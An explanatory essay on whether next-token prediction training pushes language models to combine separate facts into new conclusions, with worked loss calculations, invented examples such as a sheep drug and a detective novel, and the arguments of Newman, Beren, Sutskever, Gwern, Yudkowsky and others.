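# Does next-token training push language models to synthesise what they know?

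## What next-token training is, and what counts as synthesis or insight

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers make one by adjusting a neural network until it gives high probability to each *token* (a word or a fragment of a word) in a very large body of existing writing, given the tokens before it. This is next-token prediction, and a model that has had no other training is a *base model*. Developers usually then train the model further, for instance by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generates text and receives a reward score for it. Researchers disagree about whether next-token prediction alone pushes a model to combine separate facts into conclusions that nobody wrote down.

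In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an interview released by the Dwarkesh Podcast on 8 August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that models had memorised more or less all human knowledge but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and that a cure follows. He asked whether we shouldn't expect the same of the models.

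Amodei was not sure. He thought that models already showed ordinary creativity, such as that needed to write a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy, and drew the connections an ordinary person would, but were not yet skilled enough to make big discoveries. He granted that this left something unexplained, since the models knew far more than any person and that should have given them an advantage, especially in biology, where discovery depends on knowing a great many things. He guessed that they were "on the cusp" of putting those things together. When Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* reprinted the puzzle in February 2025, Patel still reported no good answers. In June 2026, he said that AI had crossed this threshold. That November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic and OpenAI each shared a computer-checked AI proof of a conjecture from 1979. How much of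 the change comes from next-token prediction, and how much from what developers have added to it, is a separate question. The first step is to describe what the training does.

### The loss, and what a training step changes

Training tries to lower a single number, the *loss*, which is the model's average surprise at the text. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, it is

L = −(1/n) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

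Here p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that the model assigns to the actual second token given the first, and ln is the natural logarithm, so surprise is measured in *nats*. A token that the model predicts with certainty has a surprise of 0 nats. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 1/1000 has a surprise of 6.9.

Take the sentence "Ice floats on water", count each word as one token, and make up some probabilities:

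| Token | Probability the model gives it | Surprise in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| floats | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| on | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The surprises add up to 9.94, and dividing by four gives a loss of about 2.49 nats per token. Most of the loss comes from the opening word, which nobody could have guessed. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) write the same objective with the sign flipped, as a sum of log-probabilities that training maximises, averaged over the texts in the training data.

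During training, the model always predicts from the true text, never from its own guesses. Suppose that after "Ice" it puts most of its probability on "cream", but the next word is "floats". The training program records how little probability the model gave "floats", then supplies "Ice floats" and scores the next prediction from there. This is called *teacher forcing*. During generation, the program instead draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. If it draws "cream", the model has to continue from "Ice cream". People call both procedures next-token prediction, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this has harmed the debate, because a model can fail in one without failing in the other.

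The training program uses the loss to adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers, typically billions of them, on which its behaviour depends. For each weight, the program calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and a gradient step moves every weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss. If a step raises the probability of "floats" from 0.05 to 0.10, the surprise at that token falls from 3.00 to 2.30 nats, and the loss on the sentence falls from 2.49 to 2.31.

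The step does nothing else. It does not store "ice floats" in a database, compare it with what the model has picked up about density, or work out any consequence. But the loss on a late token also changes the computation the model performs on earlier tokens, because the later prediction draws on it. The model also uses the same weights for every other text, so a step taken on this sentence may change its predictions about icebergs too, for better or worse.

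Training puts *pressure* on a model to do something only in the sense that some change in the weights would make the model do it and would lower the loss. So there is pressure to combine facts only where combining them raises the probability of tokens that occur in the training text. There is no pressure to draw a true and useful conclusion that appears nowhere in the data and doesn't help predict anything in it. Even where there is pressure, training may not produce the behaviour, because the gradient describes small changes from the current weights. If memorising a passage lowers the loss sooner than working it out, training may lead to memorising and never reach a better solution that relies on inference.

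### What the format can express

It is tempting to settle the whole question by pointing at the format: a thing that emits one word after another, the thought goes, cannot be thinking ahead. The chain rule of probability shows why this is too quick. The probability of a whole text is always the product of its next-token probabilities:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

For the sentence about ice, that product is 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 0.000048, roughly one chance in 21,000. Its negative logarithm is 9.94, the total surprise from before. The rule holds for any distribution over texts, including essays by someone who plans each one in full before writing the first line. A predictor that got every next-token probability exactly right would produce those essays, token by token, with the right frequencies. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this argument the most tempting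 defence of next-token prediction. It is correct as a claim about what a predictor can represent, given enough context, memory and computation.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes videos explaining mathematics, describes a thought experiment that seems to suggest the opposite. A person locked in a box receives a slip of paper, predicts what comes next on it, forgets doing so, and then gets another slip. Shown the resulting essay, the person could plausibly call it awful and nothing like what they would have written. But by the chain rule, if the person had predicted their own writing perfectly at every slip, the result would have been one of their own essays. So either the predictions were imperfect or they were predictions of somebody else's writing.

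A perfect predictor of what people write gives each continuation the probability that people would write it. If nobody has found the cause of a disease, the best next token after "The cause of this disease is" may well be "unknown", even if the answer follows from facts scattered across other texts. Sanderson made much the same point to Patel, asking what in training would make a model more likely to produce the connection that carries all the substance, since such a connection is by nature unlikely. Patel replied that reasoning about data is more useful than reasoning about architecture or loss functions. He guessed that laboratories use training problems that can only be solved by joining two fields, and said a model trained on them would learn to join fields. His answer depends on the training material rather than the form of the objective, and the material in his example is not ordinary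 text.

Another common objection is that errors accumulate. If each generated token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in a 200-token answer is over 86%. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the arithmetic but deny that it identifies the main problem. The objection assumes that the model has already learned to predict each token accurately, in which case an added procedure that checks the output and backtracks might still rescue the answer. The chain rule guarantees only that an accurate predictor exists. Neither argument establishes whether training produces one, so the dispute is about what training finds and what the data contain.

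### Two facts in two documents

An invented case, similar to Patel's, shows what synthesis means here. A neurology paper reports that people with Harlow's disease go numb in the hands because they lack enzyme K. A veterinary journal reports that tolvane, a drug for sheep, raises enzyme K. No document mentions both findings. Anyone who considered them together would think of testing tolvane on people with Harlow's disease. A *synthesis* is a conclusion like this one, which follows from several facts together but from none of them alone. The *bridge* is the middle term that links the facts, in this case enzyme K.

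A model might arrive at tolvane in different ways. In the first, a doctor pastes both papers into the prompt and asks what might help these patients. The model has to notice that both papers mention enzyme K and infer that tolvane might help. This is combining facts in the prompt. It takes some skill at reading and inference, but neither the disease nor the drug needs to have appeared in the model's training data.

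The doctor could instead ask only which drug raises the enzyme that Harlow's patients lack, without supplying the papers. Both papers were in the training data, perhaps billions of words apart. The bridge appears nowhere in the text, so to answer immediately the model must get from the disease to enzyme K and from enzyme K to tolvane using only its weights. This is *latent composition*. If the model is allowed to write "These patients lack enzyme K" first, the bridge is in the text and the model has only one fact left to recall. *Chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and a correct answer that depends on it does not demonstrate latent composition.

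Finally, suppose that nobody asks about the disease. A vet asks the model to correct the punctuation of the sheep paper, and the model returns the corrected text with a note that tolvane ought to be tried on people with Harlow's disease. This would be an unprompted *insight*, meaning a synthesis that is new, valuable and not requested in the prompt. It has to be new because, if a third paper had already proposed the treatment, the model might just be repeating it. The value condition excludes unprompted but worthless connections, such as the essayist Gwern's example in *LLM Daydreaming* that one can buy kohl at Kohl's, the American department store. And if the prompt asks for the link, whoever wrote it has already done the hardest part, which is to pick these two facts out of everything else. A store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs, and almost none of them yield anything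 useful.

Evidence that a model has one of these abilities does not show that it has the others. A model that joins two papers in its prompt may be unable to join the same facts from memory. A model that answers the doctor's question from memory can connect the disease to the drug when the question directs it to, but it may not even begin to make that connection while correcting a vet's commas. Nor does a model's failure to mention tolvane show that it cannot combine the two facts, since it may simply have had no prompt to look for a connection. The Marginal Revolution blogger made a similar point in 2023, quipping that models had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but by 2025 found this less clear.

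Patel's complaint was mostly that models lack unprompted insight, whereas a person would *notice* the cure. Amodei's sonnet does little to answer him, because a user asks for it. Gwern distinguishes prompted from unprompted insight, observing that models can synthesise information in ways that come close to insight when given the right hints, but not without them. Similarly, a proof of the conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979 may be an impressive discovery, but it isn't unprompted, because somebody had already asked the question.

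There are three main positions on whether next-token training supplies these abilities. The first is that the objective does not reward synthesis, because the tokens that depend on it are too rare to affect the average much. Amodei told Patel that he would turn to an explanation of this kind if bigger models stopped improving, which he did not expect. The second, which is much closer to Amodei's own view, is that synthesis comes with scale because good prediction requires it. A model has to work out a sum to predict its answer, and has to work out what a character believes to predict the next word of a story. The third, which Gwern defends, is that a trained model has the raw materials for insights but needs something added before it can have them, such as a background search through pairs of ideas and a critic to reject most of them.

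## The case that the training objective does not reward synthesis

People who doubt that next-token training leads to synthesis usually start from the training text. In *Process vs. Product* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman argued that a finished text leaves out most of the work behind it. Beren, a blogger on AI, argued in August 2025 that a model trained on text learns to write what people would write, even where that differs from the truth. Both arguments lead to the claim that the loss hardly falls when a model draws a connection that few people have written down, and doesn't fall at all when the connection has had no effect on any text.

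### The work behind a finished text

Newman observed that the training data for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, probably included the Sherlock Holmes stories but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle devised the plots. It included working computer code but not the debugging. Similarly, a textbook author might realise halfway through a chapter that the idea she is about to explain depends on one she had planned for later, and go back to change the outline. The published book shows only the final order, so a model trained on it has no example of that revision.

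Newman's test case was long multiplication. Schools teach children a procedure for it rather than showing them examples such as 3523 × 5573 = 19,633,679 and expecting them to find the pattern. GPT-4 failed to get this product right in ten attempts. Newman conceded in a note that long numbers were unusually hard for such models because of how tokens break them up, so a missing procedure is only part of the explanation. The result also applies to GPT-4, not to later models.

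In a later essay, written before GPT-5 and Claude 3 were released, Newman extended the argument to insight. His main example is DocSend, a company whose software lets people share documents securely. Somebody designing such a product could interview customers, list their ten most common requests and build an incoherent product from the list. DocSend's founders instead traced the complaints to a single problem, that people lose all control over a document once they send it. An account of the company is likely to include that conclusion, but much less likely to include the interview notes or the explanations the founders tried and dropped. Newman argued that true insights are rare in training data and that people hardly ever document the long sifting that leads to them. He also doubted that a model could produce a deep insight in one *forward pass*, the computation that yields a single token,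 since people can't produce one in a flash either. In forum comments posted as snewman, he added that another round or two of scaling wouldn't help, because nobody had large amounts of data on exploratory work.

Some text does record process, however. Mathematicians write out proofs line by line, programmers post error logs along with the fixes they tried, and scientists keep lab notebooks. Newman himself described a Google tool that learned from the sequence of edits programmers made instead of from their finished code. Starting with a blank file, it wrote a working skeleton of a program and then added features one at a time, revising earlier parts where a new feature required it. He pointed out that even this record has gaps, because an edit log doesn't capture what a programmer thinks about during a five-minute pause.

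How much this reply helps depends on the ability in question. A published proof leaves out the false starts but shows how the conclusion follows from the premises, which is what a model needs to learn for synthesis. Authors much less often record how they chose those premises from everything they knew, and their notes may not capture it either. O'Sullivan argues in *Writing is thinking* that what comes before a sentence is much vaguer and less stable than the finished sentence suggests. So Newman's argument seems considerably stronger against unprompted insight than against synthesis on request.

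One of Newman's own examples supports the same conclusion. An acquaintance needed a faster way to solve a certain class of equations for a problem in nuclear astrophysics, and asked GPT-4 how machine learning could find new methods. It suggested writing each possible method as a tree of arithmetic operations and searching through the trees with an evolutionary algorithm. The acquaintance was fairly sure that nobody had published the idea, and Newman said he didn't know what to make of it. The suggestion does look like synthesis, but the question had already named the two fields, and the acquaintance admitted that he could have got the idea himself from DeepMind's similar search for ways to multiply matrices. GPT-4 was also not a base model, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of next-token training.

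Newman's views have since changed. He observed that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and Google's mathematical system AlphaProof both relied on training data that showed the steps to a solution as well as the solution. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) described how o1 used reinforcement learning to learn to break problems into steps and correct its errors. That fits Newman's diagnosis of what ordinary text lacks. It also means that his failed multiplications don't show what models can do once developers supply the missing process. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (August 2025), he wrote that something was still missing from AI but that he didn't know what, and that "insight" was probably a crude label for many different things.

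### Equal weight on every token

Newman's other complaint is that the loss gives every word the same weight, no matter how important the word is. He argued that if the training text reads "The capital of France is Paris", then "The capital city of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome" count as equally good attempts, because each differs from the original by one word.

The formula for the loss partly supports Newman. If a model splits its probability evenly between "of" and "city" after "The capital", its surprise at "of" is 0.69 nats. Its surprise at "Paris" is the same if it splits its probability evenly between "Paris" and "Rome" at the end of the sentence. The loss does not penalise the mistake about Rome more heavily. Newman cited a Microsoft researcher's estimate that reasoning comes up only once in every twenty or thirty words, and inferred that most of the training goes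 into matching tone and style. He thought this helped to explain why the models of the time were much better at surface appearance than at deep thought.

But words with equal weight can differ in how much room they leave for improvement. If people write "capital city" one time in twenty, even a perfect predictor will have an average surprise of about 0.2 nats at that point, while the surprise at "Paris" can fall almost to zero. Once a model has learned how often people use each phrase, it has little more to gain from style, and a larger share of the remaining gains must come from words that depend on facts and inferences. Equal weighting could therefore explain why a model learns style early, but it gives no reason to think that learning stops there.

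### A sum on rare connections

The remaining gains could still be too small to matter. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Newman, so a corpus of 10 trillion is modest. Suppose the story of tolvane, the invented sheep drug, were changed so that somebody had published the idea of giving it to people with Harlow's disease. A model that had connected the drug with the disease might then predict 100 tokens in the corpus better, giving each about twenty times as much probability as before, which saves 3 nats per token. The total saving of 300 nats would lower the average loss over the 10 trillion tokens by 3 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per token.

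By comparison, learning a common regularity, such as a habit in the use of commas, might lower the loss by only 0.01 nats on each token it affects, but it would affect 1% of all tokens.

| What the model learns | Tokens affected | Saving on each | Fall in the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit in the use of commas | 100 billion | 0.01 nats | 10⁻⁴ |
| A rare connection that somebody published | 100 | 3 nats | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
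| A connection that left no trace in any text | 0 | none | 0 |

The commas matter over three million times more. The bottom row describes the tolvane story as first told, if the link affects nothing anyone writes. If somebody publishes the idea later, the next corpus will contain it, but by then it will no longer be new.

A connection can leave a trace in the training text even if nobody has stated it. For example, some farmers with Harlow's disease might absorb tolvane while treating their sheep, and mention online that their hands feel better in the lambing season. Even if none of them linked the improvement to tolvane, a model that did would predict their posts slightly better.

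A model can learn something that has only a tiny effect on its average loss. If a minor poet's birthplace makes a difference of 3 nats on 100 tokens, learning it lowers the average loss by the same 3 × 10⁻¹¹, yet models retain far more raw facts than any person, as Newman himself remarks. They can do so because the training program calculates each step from one batch of text rather than the whole corpus. When a batch includes the poet, the loss on her birthplace contributes to that step.

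A doubter can accept this and still hold that the training objective does not reward synthesis. The model can predict the birthplace reliably only by storing it. When trained on the published papers on tolvane, it can also store "tolvane may help with Harlow's disease" as one more fact. The model may then learn this connection from the 100 tokens without learning anything about how to find the next one.

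A better reply is that one general habit of combining facts could help in a great many rare cases, and the gains would add up. Matching the commas would take about 3.3 million connections of the size in the table. Together they would account for some 330 million tokens, or one in every 30,000. The estimate Newman cited for reasoning, one word in twenty or thirty, is at least a thousand times higher. Much of that reasoning won't involve combining separate facts, but only a small fraction would need to.

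The habit that training rewards may be narrow, though. An author who joins two findings usually describes both before drawing the conclusion, so the model has the premises in front of it when it predicts the conclusion. This gives the model practice at combining facts in a prompt, but much less at latent composition, and hardly any at pointing out a connection during an unrelated task such as proofreading. Even for facts in the prompt, the model may memorise millions of separate links instead of learning a general habit.

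### What people would write

Beren's argument would apply even to a model that had acquired the habit. *Pretraining* is the stage in which a model learns to predict a fixed body of text, such as a copy of the web. It moves the model towards the distribution of that text, and more data and computation make the match closer. If everyone on the web regards a problem as unsolved, a model that matches the web more closely will also more closely match people who haven't solved it.

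Beren's example is the prompt "The solution to alignment is:", where *alignment* means making AI systems do what people intend. A model that had somehow worked out the solution would still make a bad prediction by writing it down, because it has also learned that nobody has solved alignment and that people often say so. The same is true of the disease whose cause is best completed as "unknown". Beren then considers some ways around this problem.

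One way to try to get a solution to alignment from a language model is to write a cleverer prompt, such as one saying that the year is 2050 and that what follows comes from a textbook on how to solve alignment. Beren argues that on today's internet such a passage would likely appear in discussions of prompting or on some very strange forums, neither of which is likely to contain the solution. Another way is to train the model on examples of questions followed by answers. The model then predicts what an imaginary question-answerer would say instead of what a random internet user would say. But this question-answerer isn't omniscient, and would most likely reply that alignment is a difficult problem with no recognised solution.

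The 2050 textbook is a rather weak prompt because it announces a discovery without supplying any evidence for it. Research papers, by contrast, present data and then state what follows, and some of the papers in any large corpus were the first to report a real discovery. If a base model is given the introduction, methods and results of a sound but unpublished study, the conclusion its authors would write will often be true, so a model that predicts it correctly also makes a discovery. Beren's answer is that a prompt may have to contain so much information that whoever writes it has almost derived the result already, like the doctor who pastes in both papers.

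His argument from the distribution of text is also weaker for some kinds of further training, so it applies mainly to base models. As he says, training on example answers is still next-token prediction on different text. But companies also adjust models according to how helpful people find their outputs, and *Teaching AI to reason* points out that this rewards whatever the raters prefer, whether or not it is the most likely text. Beren accepts that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original data, at least in areas where somebody can judge the results.

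### Where prediction and truth part

Beren holds that getting better at prediction at first mostly makes a model more accurate about the world, but does so less as training continues. A model can't reliably predict what follows "5 + 4 =" without learning some arithmetic, but later improvements increasingly come from predicting the mistakes that people make.

Next-token loss can penalise a model for favouring the right answer. Suppose that 60% of the texts that discuss a question give the right answer and the other 40% repeat a popular mistake. A model that guesses, giving each answer a probability of 50%, has an average loss of 0.69 nats. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99% and the mistake 1% has a much higher average loss, 1.85 nats. The loss is lowest, at 0.67 nats, when the model gives the mistake a probability of 40%. Gradient steps would therefore push the accurate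 model towards the popular mistake.

Beren speculates that scaling could undo a discovery. Children learning English often say "goed" for a while because they apply a rule too widely, then stop as they learn the exceptions. In the same way, a model of some intermediate size might go beyond the abilities of the people who wrote its data, then lose the extra ability as it grew and matched them more closely. The training objective leaves this possibility open, but he offers no experiment to support it.

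A text usually contains clues to which answer its author will give, but the calculation about the popular mistake assumes it doesn't. A university textbook and a rambling forum post differ from the first line. A model that has learned which answer is right, and which sort of writer gets it right, will predict both texts better than one that gives the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40% in every context. A low loss is therefore compatible with the truth being stored somewhere in the weights, and may even require it. But the loss doesn't reward stating the truth in a context where the author would have got it wrong.

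Beren takes seriously the opposing view, quoted from Janus's essay *Simulators*, that a body of text implies more than any of its authors knew, and he doesn't claim that a model can never go beyond its data. He thinks it should be possible to derive new knowledge by combining what people have written, and is surprised that models do this so poorly, since a person who had memorised everything would probably do better. But he adds that many explanations may fit the same text, and that a model which only reads can't run an experiment to choose between them. Even in the tolvane case, the two papers give a reason to test the drug but don't establish that it works.

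### Knowing without saying

Beren suspects that models already have many discoveries "locked up" inside them, and by "knowing" an answer he means that somebody could extract it from the model somehow. This covers two different situations. A model might have linked tolvane to Harlow's disease internally but never show the link in its output. Or it might have stored the two papers separately, and make the link only when a prompt leads it to. The stored papers alone are therefore no evidence that the model has already made the link.

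There is good evidence that models can have abilities they don't show by default. The programmer Simon Willison describes chess tests that the blogger Dynomight ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model played much better when the prompt included just three examples of positions and valid moves, and also when it was encouraged to repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next. With such changes, it played almost as well as OpenAI's 3.5 instruct model. But people have published huge numbers of chess games, so a prompt can direct a model towards a kind of text that appeared many times in its training data. An undiscovered treatment has no published examples for a prompt to direct the model towards, so the chess results don't show that models have hidden discoveries.

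Sometimes a model has the relevant fact and fails to use it. In *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, Newman retells a Microsoft researcher's story about asking a language model to explain an online shop's sales. Sales were flat from October to February except for a rise in December, and the shop had run an advertisement early that month. The researcher asked whether the advertisement was likely to have caused the rise, and the model said yes, without taking Christmas shopping into account. Newman thought the hard part was picking the relevant fact, that sales rise every December, out of everything the model had learned.

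Another explanation, based on Beren's argument, is that agreement may simply be the most likely continuation when a text describes an advertisement, then a rise in sales, and ends with a question about the link. The model would give the same answer whether it couldn't find the relevant fact or had merely learned that people in its position tend not to mention it, so we can't tell from the answer which happened. Asking it what usually happens to sales in December would show whether it had the fact, but would also give away the connection.

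### Direct and indirect reward

Newman and Beren are right that next-token training does not directly reward synthesis. No gradient step raises the probability of a conclusion because it is true or because it would be valuable to write down.

This doesn't rule out an indirect reward. Nobody has written down most sums of two twelve-digit numbers, so training can't directly reward a model for getting those right. A model that has learned to add will still get them right, because the procedure that helps it predict the sums in the corpus also works for the others. A doubter who claims that next-token training can't lead to new connections would have to show that the connections people have already written down teach no skill that carries over to new ones. Neither Newman nor Beren shows this. However, the comparison with addition may be too generous to the models, since addition has a short procedure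 that works for any two numbers, and nobody has found one for deciding which two facts are worth putting together.

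## The case that predicting text well requires synthesis

People who think that prediction leads to synthesis point out that text is written by people who notice events and reason about them. A model that learns to predict this text picks up the easy regularities early, such as spelling and stock phrases. After that, apart from unpredictable choices of wording, the remaining loss is on tokens that depend on what happened or on what somebody worked out. The model can lower this loss further only by modelling the events and the reasoning, which means combining facts wherever an event or a writer's conclusion depended on several at once.

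### The last page of a detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known version of this argument on 15 March 2023, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. He asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot (transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). On the last page, the detective gathers everybody and says he is about to name the culprit. The model has to predict the name.

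Suppose a detective novel has ten suspects and the next token is the culprit's name. A model that gives each suspect the same probability has a loss of 2.30 nats on that token. A model that uses the clues to give the culprit a probability of 95% has a loss of 0.05 nats. Reducing the loss on this token that much may require understanding the whole book.

A model can get part of this improvement in prediction without reasoning from the clues. If it has read reviews of the novel, it may remember who did it. If it has read many other detective novels, it may have learned that the culprit is rarely the person the police arrest early in the book. If such rules of thumb reliably cut the list to four equally likely suspects, the surprise falls to 1.39 nats without the model using any clues. The example is also a weak guide to whether models can reach new conclusions, because a model that solves the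 case recovers what the author already knew when choosing the murderer and planting the clues.

Sutskever claimed more generally that text is "a projection of the world", and that a network which compresses text well ends up representing whatever produced it. His evidence included an experiment from before the first GPT model, in which OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that one of its units tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network had learned a hidden cause of the text by predicting it. But a reviewer's opinion affects words throughout a review, so tracking it helps a model predict many tokens, and doing so doesn't involve joining separate facts.

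People may learn in a similar way. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the human brain also predicts what it will sense next. The comparison makes it less surprising that prediction leads to understanding, though children can also experiment with objects and observe the results.

### What is left when the easy part is done

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in May 2020 in response to OpenAI's GPT-3, describes how the loss falls as a model learns English. The figures are rough and in bits per character (a bit is 0.69 nats).

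| What the model has learned | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common letters and spaces are | about 5 |
| Which words exist, and how punctuation works | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to appear together | just under 3 |
| How to write sentences that mostly make sense | about 2 |
| As much as a human reader | about 0.7 |

Once a language model's sentences make sense, the remaining improvements in its predictions look tiny. Gwern's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" does less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets it right. Tracking whether a character is alive or dead improves prediction by ten-thousandths of a bit or less.

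Gwern uses the same kind of arithmetic that made rare connections look negligible beside commas, but draws the opposite conclusion. Once a model has learned to predict commas, further improvement has to come from elsewhere, and in Gwern's words "the last bits are deepest". The model still falls short of a human reader in understanding cause and effect, using common sense, and keeping track of a dozen people scheming against one another at dinner. Each of these abilities improves the prediction of only a few passages.

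Gwern also gives a reason why training might find general methods as well as memorised answers. Neural networks are "lazy", in that they learn memorised fragments and superficial cues quickest. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a procedure for addition would take up, so storing them works better when there is little text. But it can't store every sum on the internet. With enough text, the list would grow far bigger than the procedure, and addition itself would be the simplest way to predict the sums.

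This reasoning applies more to some problems than to others. A model can have a separate solution for each very common problem, and it may see too few examples of a very rare one to do anything but memorise them. Gwern expects the pressure towards general methods to come from the problems in between, which are similar but not identical. Combining two findings in medicine and combining two in metallurgy might be such problems, if a network can learn what they have in common.

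The *scaling hypothesis* is the claim that a simple, uniform network will develop increasingly sophisticated behaviour as it gets larger, because that behaviour is the easiest way to do well on so many different tasks. Gwern had found the underlying argument logically impeccable but unconvincing. He thought the approach might need more text than exists, or that a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 convinced him. It was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and could pick up tasks, such as unscrambling anagrams, from examples in the prompt, without having been trained specifically to do them.

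A blog post called *larger language models may disappoint you* points out that knowing what a model would have to do in the limit doesn't tell us when real models will get close. Its author says the enthusiasts' usual argument about timing relies entirely on GPT-3 having been smarter than GPT-2. That was a single step, and although many larger models have followed, developers have usually given them other kinds of training too, which makes them harder to use as evidence about prediction alone.

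### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained to predict human text can become cleverer than the people who wrote it, because predicting a writer can be harder than imitating one. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Somebody writes a line by picking 89 and 97 and multiplying them to get 8,633. A model that reads the line from the left sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the 89. Imitating the page is easy because any correct line will do, but predicting it requires the factors of the particular number shown, and nobody knows a practical way to find those if the primes have 300 digits.

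Ordinary text contains milder versions of the same problem. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, which the scientists may not have been able to foresee. An author may spend days on a paragraph that a model has to predict as it goes along. Mistakes can also make the task harder, because to predict a writer's careless slip, a model needs to know how that writer tends to go wrong.

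Yudkowsky concluded that the task is harder than being a human, and several commenters objected. One thought it unfair to compare a human who only has to function normally with a model that has to predict the internet almost perfectly. Another complained that Yudkowsky had retreated in the discussion to a weaker claim, that being human isn't enough to solve the task. The weaker claim is enough to show that the objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. But an objective can reward a skill that training doesn't produce. Chess also rewards improvement past the human level, and practising it doesn't make anybody play perfectly. Similarly, the loss rewards factoring the product of two primes, but Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't manage it for large primes.

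Janus's essay *Simulators*, which Beren was answering, compares a trained model to the laws of physics. Physicists infer those laws from a limited number of observations, yet the laws also apply to situations that have never occurred. Similarly, a model trained on many people's writing could learn the rules by which situations and characters develop, and apply them to combinations that none of the writers described. This would be a form of synthesis, limited by what the texts jointly imply, which may go well beyond what the best of the writers knew. However, Janus also says that a couple of pages of text leave most of the situation behind them undetermined.

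Yudkowsky rejects the word "simulator" as well as "imitator". He says that someone who predicts how a flint axe will chip doesn't do it mainly by behaving like flint. This is a disagreement about what happens inside the model, and it matters less here than what the two views share, which is that predicting text can require modelling what the text describes as well as the person writing it. For example, if a doctor records the course of a disease she doesn't understand, a model would have to represent the disease as well as her thinking to predict what happens next.

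### A pattern that no doctor noticed

This medical case comes closest to answering Patel's complaint. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, credits it to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Patients have a new disease, and their doctors write down what they see, for example that a bat farmer has a cough and later spikes a fever. The doctors don't need a theory of the disease to write this. A weak model can predict "fever" with some success just because coughs and fevers tend to appear together in text, but to do much better it needs something like a theory of the disease.

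Some invented numbers illustrate how the loss could reward one. Suppose each record shows whether the patient has a rash and whether their blood sodium is low, and ends with "recovered" or "relapsed". The four combinations of signs are equally common.

| Rash | Low sodium | Share who relapse |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 90% |
| No | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | 10% |

Half of the patients with a rash relapse, and so do half of those without one. The same goes for sodium, so a doctor who checked the signs one at a time would find nothing. To a model that hasn't found the pattern either, the last word is a coin toss and costs −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats. A model that combines the signs can give the likelier outcome a probability of 90% and be right nine times in ten. Its average cost is

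−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.325 nats

A model can therefore lower its training loss by 0.368 nats per record by learning a connection that no doctor has noticed. The disease itself produces the pattern in the records, so the pattern is there whether or not anyone has recognised it.

Memorising past patients' outcomes does little to help a model predict the next patient's, and a large model may be trained on each record only once, if at all. Gwern notes that GPT-3's training amounted to about half a pass through its data.

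The outcome is also a fact about the patient, so at that token Beren's gap between what is true and what people would write nearly disappears. The gap returns when the doctor offers an explanation, so a model could use the connection in all its predictions and never state it. A researcher could find the connection by giving the model made-up records and checking how its prediction changes when the signs do, but she would first have to suspect that there was something to find.

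### Languages that the model never sees twice

If memorising is the main obstacle, one way to test the argument is to remove the opportunity to memorise. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) did this in *Learning to Learn a Language*. They trained a network of about 300 million weights to predict the next byte (a number from 0 to 255, the unit in which computers store text) over 150 billion bytes that contained no human language. Every training sequence came from a new artificial language, which their program made up and never used again.

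Each language is a small machine with between 8 and 32 internal values. At each step, the program calculates new values from a few of the others, each by a rule it has drawn at random, and usually adds a little noise. It then turns the first eight values into binary digits that form one byte, and the network receives only these bytes. Some values change only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, so a sequence has slow patterns as well as fast ones.

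Knowing what these languages have in common gets a model some of the way. Beyond that, it can lower the loss only by inferring from the bytes so far which language it is reading. The best possible prediction is an average over languages, weighted by how probable each one now is:

p(next byte | bytes so far) = Σ p(next byte | language, bytes so far) × p(language | bytes so far)

Suppose there are only two languages, A and B, and a text is equally likely to be in either. In A, the letter y follows x 90% of the time, and in B, 50%. The best first prediction is a 70% chance that y follows x. If y follows x three times in a row, the probability that the text is in A rises to 85%, and the predicted chance of y after the next x rises to 84%. Next-token training pushes the network towards something that gives similar answers, although nobody programs this calculation into it.

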